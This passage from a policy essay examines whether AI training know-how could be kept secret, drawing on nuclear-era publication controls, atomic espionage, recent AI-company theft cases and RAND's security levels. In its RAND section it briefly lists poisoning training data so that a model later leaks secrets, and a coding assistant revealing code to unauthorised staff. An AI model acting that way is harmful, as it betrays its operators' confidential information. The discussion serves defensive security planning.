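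Headlines about parity deserve similar caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But the British and American institutes found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

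None of these figures directly measures how long a secret lasts. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which all of them measure, from the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. A government planning containment wants to know the second, which must be forecast because it depends on the follower's future chips and staff. The figures also count from a model's release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same score privately before then. A closed competitor may also match a result sooner than any open-weight developer and not disclose it.

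### Rediscovery, distillation, leaks and hiring

The developer of an open-weight model can also catch up without rediscovering anything, by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation of how laboratories with few chips keep up, and guesses that it cuts the computation they need several times over. Distillation does not take much data; DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of text to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude, and MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens.

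A developer that distils a model such as Claude copies its capabilities without learning how it was trained. Secrecy about training methods would not hinder this copying, but the sanctioned project could prevent it by limiting who may use its models. The developer usually still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning, so distillation does not remove the need for know-how.

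Leaks and hiring pass on some of the method, but evidently not all of it. Epoch AI lists gossip among researchers and moves between companies as ways techniques spread, without estimating how much each contributes. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still use far more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be hard to explain if they were receiving the complete method.

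Outsiders have difficulty separating these channels for any single model. Comparisons of word choice hint that DeepSeek once trained on text from OpenAI's models, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. R1 probably came from a mixture of independent work and borrowed text, helped by the knowledge that o1 existed. RoseTTAFold is a clearer example because its makers had an outline of AlphaFold 2 but no recipe to copy.

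Because the other channels shorten the lag, rediscovery alone should take longer than the table suggests. An exclusive regime would also leave outsiders with fewer chips for testing ideas. But nobody has observed AI development under such conditions, so any specific estimate of the extra time is a guess.

### What makes a secret short-lived

How soon others rediscover a secret depends mainly on how many teams are looking for it. If *n* outside teams each have the same small chance *h* of finding a method in any month, the average wait for the first success is about 1/(*n* × *h*) months. At a chance of 1 per cent a month, the wait is two months with fifty teams and fifty months, or more than four years, with two. Real teams read the same papers and so tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the wait with many teams longer than the formula gives, but the number of teams still makes a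 large difference.

Proof that a method works raises both numbers. More teams join the search, and those already searching no longer spend time wondering whether an answer exists. Quick tests raise *h*, because a team that can try an idea in an afternoon will try hundreds in a year. The chance is also higher when most of the pieces have already been published, as they had been for the Livermore physicists.

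A government could therefore treat a secret as short-lived if outsiders know that the method works and can test guesses on a small number of chips, and if dozens of capable teams have a reason to look for it. The AI cases suggest planning for such a secret to last months, perhaps half a year. Most compact recipes for improving small models would fall into this group, which is a problem because they are also the secrets most worth hiding.

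A secret could last for years if nobody outside suspects that the method exists, if it helps only in the largest training runs, and if few teams are able to look for it. The hydrogen bomb met the last two conditions, yet the Soviet Union took only about three years to develop its own. A method that also depends on tacit knowledge should stay secret longer.

These categories can change. If the sanctioned project announces that it has trained a model with a tenth of the usual computation, every outside team learns that some method can do this, even without the details. The government would have to revise its estimates after each announcement, and it might sometimes do better to keep the result secret.

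## Classifying research and reviewing publications

Researchers outside the sanctioned project would normally publish the training methods they discover. A government has its best chance of containing a method just before publication, while only a few people know it. Nuclear physicists tried to stop their own publications in 1939, before any government asked them to.

### The physicists' pact

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might follow. He wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard with "Nuts!" but later accepted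 the majority view of their small group, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

Szilard's circle proposed a wider pact in a telegram to Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, as did the American groups that Szilard approached.

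Joliot and his two colleagues refused. They disliked secrecy and feared losing the money to develop nuclear power if others published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. A mistaken news report had led them to think an American group had already announced the key result. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, which was too high but prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

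Some American physicists went on withholding papers. In 1940 the Columbia group kept back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper describing the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium, although he did not realise that was what he had described. Then in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter on the first step of that route from two Berkeley physicists who had not seen its connection with fission.

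The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review committee. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official history of the bomb project, editors sent Breit any paper they had doubts about, he usually circulated it to his subcommittee, and he told the editor whether to print it. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. The scheme was voluntary, and within weeks it covered all American fission research.

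Withholding the carbon result may have made a difference. German physicists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

AI lacks several of the conditions that helped Breit. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and France was falling to Germany while Breit wrote his letters. AI researchers can post papers online without an editor's approval. In 1939, a single team of three was enough to defeat the pact.

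### What the missing papers revealed

Outsiders noticed that journals were publishing less. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, according to the Russian science site Scientific Russia. In 1940 Flerov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a Soviet colleague of Flerov's who recalled that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed.

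The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* recounts that he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former chief, got no reply, and then wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Spies were probably more important than the letter. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but the police chief, Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

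The law creating an exclusive regime would be public, but gaps in published AI research could still help a rival. If papers on one topic stopped appearing while papers on related topics continued, the rival could infer that the missing topic had useful methods. Reviewers could obscure this pattern by withholding some harmless papers too, though this would further harm science.

### The Smyth Report

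In 1945, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published part of its secret work on the atomic bomb in a history by Henry Smyth, usually called the Smyth Report. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that the officials in charge of secrecy also wanted a report, because so many people knew something that leaks were certain and an official account would limit what anyone could say.

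Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American practice, gives the rules for what could go in. Each item had to meet at least one condition on every line:

- It was important for understanding the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
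- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or fifteen competent people, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The test for rediscovery in the rules is whether a given team could do it by a given deadline, and a reviewer of AI research could use the same test. The rules excluded, for example, what the barriers used to enrich uranium were made of.

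Smyth thought the biggest disclosure had been the bombing of Hiroshima itself. He doubted that his report had helped other countries much, and estimated that further secrecy might have delayed them by a few months, or even a year or two. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion. He also argued that Congress could hardly have debated civilian control of atomic energy with less information.

### Secret from birth

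Congress made secrecy the default for the rest. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "Restricted Data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power. An early draft had left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but the two proved hard to separate and the final law covered both.

Restricted Data later included the Livermore physicists' own notebooks. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified" because no official has to decide that it is secret. Quist explains that this applies even to privately funded research. A private researcher may lawfully produce such data but then have no right to possess it, and the law forbids passing it to unauthorised people.

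Industry needed some of the information to build power stations, so Congress loosened the rules in 1954. Officials could now release data if publication carried no "undue risk" to security, whereas the 1946 law had required that it not "adversely affect" security. Since 1998, privately produced information has counted as Restricted Data only if the Energy Secretary or deputy personally decides so in writing. The Secretary first did so in 2001, for a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

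The government usually got people to comply by asking. At its request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies in 1950, and four companies gave up private research on centrifuges in the 1960s. A born-secret rule for AI would be harder to enforce through requests, since it would apply to anyone with a computer who improved a training method, and many of those people would not know they had produced a secret.

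### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials issue secrecy orders for individual inventions if they think that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". They withhold the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until they withdraw the order. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support, and the criteria for issuing them are not public, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), a policy research group. The figures below come from Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data.

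| Fiscal year | In effect at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so about one application in 1,700 led to an order.

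This power covers only people who apply for patents. A company that keeps a training recipe as a trade secret never shows it to an examiner, and a researcher who posts one online has already made it public.

### Two tests of the power to forbid publication

In 1979 *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. In *'Born Classified'*, a lawyer's commentary written during the case, Goodale (1979) pointed out how new the government's theory was. Under that theory, the government had to show only that the information met the definition of Restricted Data, not that anyone had classified or leaked it.

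Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, then issued a preliminary injunction in late March. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* quotes his reasoning that although a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator, listing published sources that already revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in another letter, which one newspaper published and several others threatened to print. The government dropped the case, the appeal ended on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in November. The injunction had delayed it by months and drawn far more people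 to the subject.

The other test concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in 1990. When he submitted the code and explanatory papers to the State Department in 1992, officials classed the program as a "defense article" that he could not export without a licence, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The controls treated posting code online as export, but printed code was sometimes exempt. The trial judge said this distinction "makes little or no sense", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

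Bernstein won in the federal appeals court in May 1999, by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that the rules amounted to a licensing scheme for scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. According to the Internet Library, an agency had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned that the ruling might not survive, and the court withdrew it to rehear the case. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government lifted most of the controls. By then, strong encryption software was circulating around the world.

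### The free-speech question

The First Amendment protects free speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning an order that stops publication in advance. They have never settled whether the government may impose it on a private person who worked out dangerous information independently. Warren's decision in the *Progressive* case was a trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the government dropped the case before higher courts could review it. Secrecy orders on private inventors raise the same problem. When the Federation of American Scientists called them a "constitutional anomaly" after the 2007 figures came out, nobody had successfully challenged them in court.

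Fletcher's withdrawn opinion still suggests how a government might design a review of AI papers that could survive a court challenge. According to the summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, a licensing scheme may delay speech only for a short, fixed period, must allow a quick appeal to a judge, and must require the censor to prove the need for suppression.

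Papers and readable code have the best claim to protection, since the court in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) treated code as a way for scientists to express ideas. The court also stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's account of the case. Nobody reads model weights as text, so a government would probably find them easier to restrict than a paper explaining how to produce them.

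### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The most detailed AI proposal for controlling research comes from MIRI, the institute that proposes a general halt. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries the text as *Article VIII* of a draft treaty. The opening clause defines five kinds of restricted research:

1. improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would make models more capable, or make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use;
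2. training spread over many sites, or designed for consumer hardware;
3. approaches to AI other than machine learning;
4. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Under the next clause, an international Research Controls division would class every restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research on their territory and give the division access to it. They could not conduct banned research and would have to prevent everyone else from doing it.

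Another clause forbids governments to assist, encourage or share banned research. It names funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it, supplying controlled tools or chips, and arranging collaborations. A university course could therefore break the treaty even if neither the lecturer nor the students trained a model.

Under the last clause, each government would have a representative in the division. The division would answer researchers' questions about what the categories cover, and it could change the definitions and the line between controlled and banned work through a procedure set elsewhere in the treaty.

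Scher and colleagues describe their research limits as narrowly targeted, but whether they are depends almost entirely on how research is classified, and the article does not state which of the five kinds are banned. Read literally, the item on cheaper use of AI covers better ways of running existing models, which the halt is supposed to allow. An exclusive regime would also need to exempt the sanctioned project, and the government in charge could use its monitoring of controlled research to collect other people's ideas for that project.

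The article bans the publication of banned research but sets no review before publication for controlled research. A government could fill the gap with pre-publication review, in which authors submit the finished paper, as physicists did to Breit, or with pre-registration, in which they submit the question, method and expected computation before they start. Scher and colleagues already require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP, so pre-registration would mainly extend oversight to ideas that need little computation. It could stop dangerous work before anyone knows the results. But researchers often cannot predict what they will find, and the register would give spies a list of promising ideas to steal.

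### Classing three papers

Suppose that a reviewer receives three imaginary papers and judges each by the MIRI categories and the Smyth rules.

**A more efficient optimiser.** An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. A university group reports that its new optimiser reaches the same accuracy with 30 per cent less computation, based on trials on small models that used a total of 10²⁰ FLOP. The trials are far below the 10²² threshold, so chip controls would not catch them. If the method works at large scale, a run at the 10²⁴ limit could do what previously took 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would fall under improvements to frontier methods. The reviewer cannot tell whether it works at that scale without a large trial, which would need permission.

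Converting the saving into months of ordinary progress would help the reviewer weigh the paper. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the low estimate used earlier, a 30 per cent saving equals about four months of progress, and more under a regime that had slowed progress. The optimiser passes the Smyth rules' rediscovery condition if fifteen people could find it within a year, but it still fails the rules if competent scientists could not deduce it from what they already know. The reviewer would probably withhold it, and should expect others to find it before long.

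Suppose a hospital trains a standard architecture on 10²⁰ FLOP to find tumours in scans. The hospital may publish because the paper improves no frontier method and the run needs no approval. The reviewer should still read the methods section, because a new way to train well on very few examples might also work for general models. If the paper contains such a technique, the reviewer could approve the clinical results and ask the hospital to leave the technique out.

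**An interpretability method.** Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. This paper shows how to find parts of a network that contribute nothing during training, which helps auditors understand the model. Developers could also skip those parts and use a fifth less computation, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress on the same assumption. The MIRI draft covers the paper because it defines its categories by a method's effects, and Article VIII makes no exception for safety research.

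Removing the passage on speed would do little good, because anyone who learns that some parts do nothing will think of skipping them. The reviewer therefore has to choose between publishing the full paper and restricting all of it. Reducing computation by a fifth seems too small a gain to justify keeping a useful safety tool from outside auditors. If the method halved the computation, the case for restriction would be much stronger, and the reviewer could send the paper to a limited list of safety researchers, as Breit did with sensitive physics papers.

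### Lost safety research and uncorrected errors

The interpretability paper shows why critics expect controls to harm safety work. Methods for understanding a model often help to improve it, and reviewers have an incentive to be strict, since people will blame them for releasing a dangerous paper but seldom notice when they block a useful one. Scientists raised a similar objection after the Second World War. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a page from the US Energy Department's information office, pressure from Manhattan Project scientists and contractors led the army to ask the physicist Richard Tolman for a policy on releasing information. His committee accepted that close control might be reasonable if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same control would weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty.

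Supporters can reply that rules can push reviewers towards openness. The Energy Department's 1998 regulations list fourteen areas of information that officials should presume to be open and six that they should presume to be secret. Under the same regulations, officials should not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. An AI regime could similarly presume that evaluation, security and most interpretability work is publishable. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, since they had not yet made a name. The Tolman committee's figure of five to ten years suggests that controls are easier to defend if they are temporary.

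The objection that secrecy lets errors persist is harder to answer. The secrecy around the carbon result worked because nobody corrected the German mistake. If the sanctioned project made a comparable mistake about the safety of its own model, outsiders could not point it out because they could not read its papers. Secrecy caused similar problems inside the Manhattan Project, where General Groves allowed people only the information they needed for their own jobs. Quist blames this rule for a significant delay in at least one case, and it allegedly also led to a near-accident with enriched uranium at Oak Ridge.

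Rival teams inside the project could check each other's results, and cleared outside experts could review the papers. That would catch some errors. But the project or its government would choose the experts and could withdraw their clearances, so they would be less free to criticise than readers of a published paper.

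## Guarding the sanctioned project against spies

Reviewing papers does not stop somebody inside the sanctioned project from copying its recipes and giving them to a rival. The Manhattan Project had fences, censored mail and its own counter-intelligence officers, but historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos and others elsewhere in the project. The officers caught none of them during the war.

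### The atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs had the best access. He had joined the German Communist Party as a student, fled to Britain in 1933, and begun calculations for the British bomb project in 1941. Later that year he offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence, out of communist conviction and because he thought Britain was wrong to hide the work from an ally. MI5, the British security service, had a 1934 report in which the German consul in Bristol called him a communist, but discounted it because it came from a Nazi official. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its own people.

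Fuchs reached Los Alamos in August 1944 and joined the theorists working on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. In June 1945, six weeks before the first test, he gave the courier Harry Gold a description of the bomb that included its main dimensions.

Theodore Hall was eighteen when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944, so investigators had little history to check. He worked on experiments that measured how evenly explosives compressed a metal core. On leave in New York that October, he sought out a Soviet contact because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. He passed on the principle of implosion. Soviet intelligence could then compare his account with Fuchs's, although neither man knew about the other.

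David Greenglass was an army machinist who helped make moulds for the explosive lenses that focused the blast inwards. He and his wife had belonged to the Young Communist League, but the army still sent him to Los Alamos. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him, and in June 1945 Greenglass gave Gold rough sketches of the moulds and accepted $500.

George Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, took a chemistry degree in Moscow, and returned in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him in 1943 without discovering where he had spent those eight years. The Army made him a radiation safety officer at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and then at Dayton, Ohio, where chemists made polonium for the bomb's trigger. Checking for radiation gave him a reason to enter many buildings. Russian officials later said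 that the first Soviet trigger followed his description, but outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

Vetting relies on records, but Hall had almost none and Koval had hidden his. A stricter rule about communist connections would have excluded Fuchs and Greenglass, but perhaps also the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had communist friends and relatives. Groves considered Oppenheimer essential, so in July 1943 he ordered his security staff to clear him.

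### How Venona exposed them

Some of the spies' reports went to Moscow as coded telegrams. Soviet clerks turned each message into digits and added random digits from a pad that only the sender and receiver had. Nobody can break this system if each page is used only once, but in 1942 the Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pages. If clerks add the same random digits *K* to two messages, *A* and *B*, a codebreaker can cancel *K* by subtracting one telegram from the other: (*A* + *K*) − (*B* + *K*) = *A* − *B*.

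American codebreakers began studying Soviet telegrams in 1943, in a programme later named Venona, and eventually read all or part of about 3,000. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner deciphered one from 1944 that listed scientists working on the bomb. By 1949 the team had read another that drew on a paper by Klaus Fuchs about uranium enrichment. MI5 did not want to reveal the codebreaking in court, so an interrogator persuaded Fuchs to confess in January 1950, more than eight years after he began spying. He was sentenced to fourteen years in prison.

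Fuchs's confession helped the FBI find Gold, Gold led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg. Hall escaped prosecution. A telegram from November 1944 gave his real name, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government would not expose Venona to convict him. Koval had left for the Soviet Union in 1948. The FBI later investigated him in secret, and the public learned of him only in 2007, when President Putin gave him a posthumous medal. Historians did not identify the fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

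Venona itself leaked. William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, told Moscow about their success by about 1948.

### How much time the spies saved

In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy concluded that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway estimates that they saved it one to two years. Those who stress espionage cite Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, who wrote in 1943 that the stolen material was immensely valuable. He learned from it which enrichment methods looked promising and that plutonium offered a second route to a bomb.

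Others stress Soviet science and uranium. Beria distrusted the stolen reports, so Soviet physicists had to repeat the measurements. By 1949 they had their own lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951. Uranium was also scarce. In 1945 Soviet teams in Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov later said this had saved about a year. The first reactor able to make plutonium in quantity did not start until June 1948.

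A bomb needs both a design and plutonium, so the date of the first test depends on whichever is ready last. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, within months of having enough plutonium. If it would have had its own design by then, stealing the American one saved little time, and the main benefit of espionage was to guide the production effort. Estimates of the time saved depend on what would have happened without espionage, so a range of one to two years is probably as exact as they can be.

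A stolen AI training method could save a rival more resources than a stolen bomb design, because a better method reduces the number of chips the rival needs, while a rival with a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium.

### Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole know-how of this more useful kind. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. The Dutch authorities had cleared him for limited work, but in 1974 his employer sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He copied designs and the names of suppliers. Frits Veerman, a colleague, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and raised the alarm. Khan's employer moved him to less sensitive work, and in December 1975 he left for Pakistan.

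Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so a theft from one company spread know-how to four countries.

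### What the West knew about the Soviet bomb

Western governments had no comparable spies inside the Soviet programme. They knew that Moscow had recruited German scientists and was mining uranium in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. They also traced shipments of purified calcium, used to make uranium metal, from a German factory. Analysts had to estimate the rest, largely from how much uranium they thought the Soviet Union could get.

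On 1 July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one eight weeks later, ten months before the CIA's earliest date and almost four years before its most probable one. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion on 3 September. On 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test, a CIA memorandum still repeated the old forecast.

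A government guarding AI secrets should not expect to discover a theft by watching a rival's progress. After stealing atomic secrets, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors, and its bomb tests released radioactive dust that could be detected. A rival that stole a more efficient training method would need fewer chips and so leave less to detect, and its trained model would release no such dust.

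### Spies in AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them, the large-cluster engineering that outsiders find hardest to learn. While still employed at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that planned to copy and improve on Google's system.

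According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google had the logs but did not discover what he was doing until December 2023, a year and a half after the first uploads.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).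 Ding, who is appealing, received a day less than twelve months in prison, whereas Fuchs got fourteen years. The United States has also sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Ding (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

One of the world's most experienced technology companies thus failed to notice a crude theft for over a year. It is unclear from the case how useful the files were to Zhisuan. A professional intelligence service would presumably have done better.

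Federal prosecutors allege something closer to traditional spying at OpenAI. On 30 September 2026, staff found an encrypted audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room, according to *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no right to attend meetings in that room. The room had no security camera, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), but cameras elsewhere had filmed him nearby on several dates.

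OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that the former engineer accused of planting a bug in an office had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In November prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Prosecutors also say that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and son used to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). No court has yet tried these allegations. If they are true, a recorder left in a room for two days could have picked up research plans that no control on files would protect.

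### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, is the fullest study of the problem. Its term "algorithmic insights" means roughly the same as algorithmic know-how. A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, and their size makes them slow to copy. But insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages, whiteboards and people's memories, and a valuable one may be short enough to explain over the phone. Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. For example, someone could explain the idea behind the transformer in a short conversation.

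An algorithmic insight also stays useful for longer than a set of weights, since a thief can apply it to each new model. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to do so, and an exclusive regime would try to keep these out of the thief's hands.

The RAND team consulted 20 experts through a workshop, worksheets and interviews. They listed 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six additions are using former employees, drawing out secrets in friendly conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Experts rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of adversary and how well defences would work. The team compared the two ratings to find where a proposed level was too weak or too strict.

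Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Adversary | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | one person, several days, up to $1,000 | intrusion detection |
| 2 | professional opportunists | one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | sharing only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
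| 3 | crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider's access | formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, travel approval |
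| 5 | the most capable states at their highest priority | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | cleared staff who each work in one compartment, no remote work, possibly living on site |

The sanctioned project would need RAND's security level 5, because it would hold secrets that every rival government wanted. RAND makes a weaker claim for this level than for the others, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The facilities and clearance systems it requires would take years to build and would probably need government help.

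Most of the weaknesses that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find are human. The experts thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a former employee, and they considered spying through people the most serious threat. The study concludes that a company may never be able to isolate its insights completely. At level 4, compartments should limit what a planted employee can take, but the employee would still be hard to detect. A newer weakness is that an AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal a secret to someone without permission to see it.

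Level 5 also conflicts with some proposals for a single project. It limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by one country and excludes routine sharing with foreign governments, so a multinational consortium such as MAGIC could not follow it as written. The consortium would need a shared clearance system, and each member state would have to trust the others' vetting as Groves trusted Britain's.

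### What each safeguard would cost

Nobody has measured how much these safeguards slow AI research. RAND expects noticeable constraints at level 3 and a fundamental change in how organisations work at levels 4 and 5, but gives no figure. Its experts mostly agreed that strong measures were costly but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Only one of them was listed as an expert in AI research, so the researchers who would work under these measures were barely represented.

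Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a 10 per cent slowdown would be worthwhile for the country, because progressing slightly more slowly is better than losing the lead to spies. The argument assumes that the safeguards work and leaves out rediscovery. If outsiders would find a method on their own within six months, perfect secrecy delays them by at most six months. A project slowed by 10 per cent loses just over a month of progress a year, so safeguards are worth having if they delay rivals by several months rather than a few weeks. A sanctioned project with no lawful competitor could accept a slower pace, although the safeguards would also slow its safety research.

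*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) calls for federal clearances and continuous security training for staff who work on the riskiest models. The main drawback is that clearances make recruiting harder. A full background check commonly takes months and tends to exclude people who have lived in countries that investigators cannot visit, and many AI researchers were born abroad. Repeated checks are better than a single one, since Hall and Greenglass decided to spy only after they had arrived at Los Alamos.

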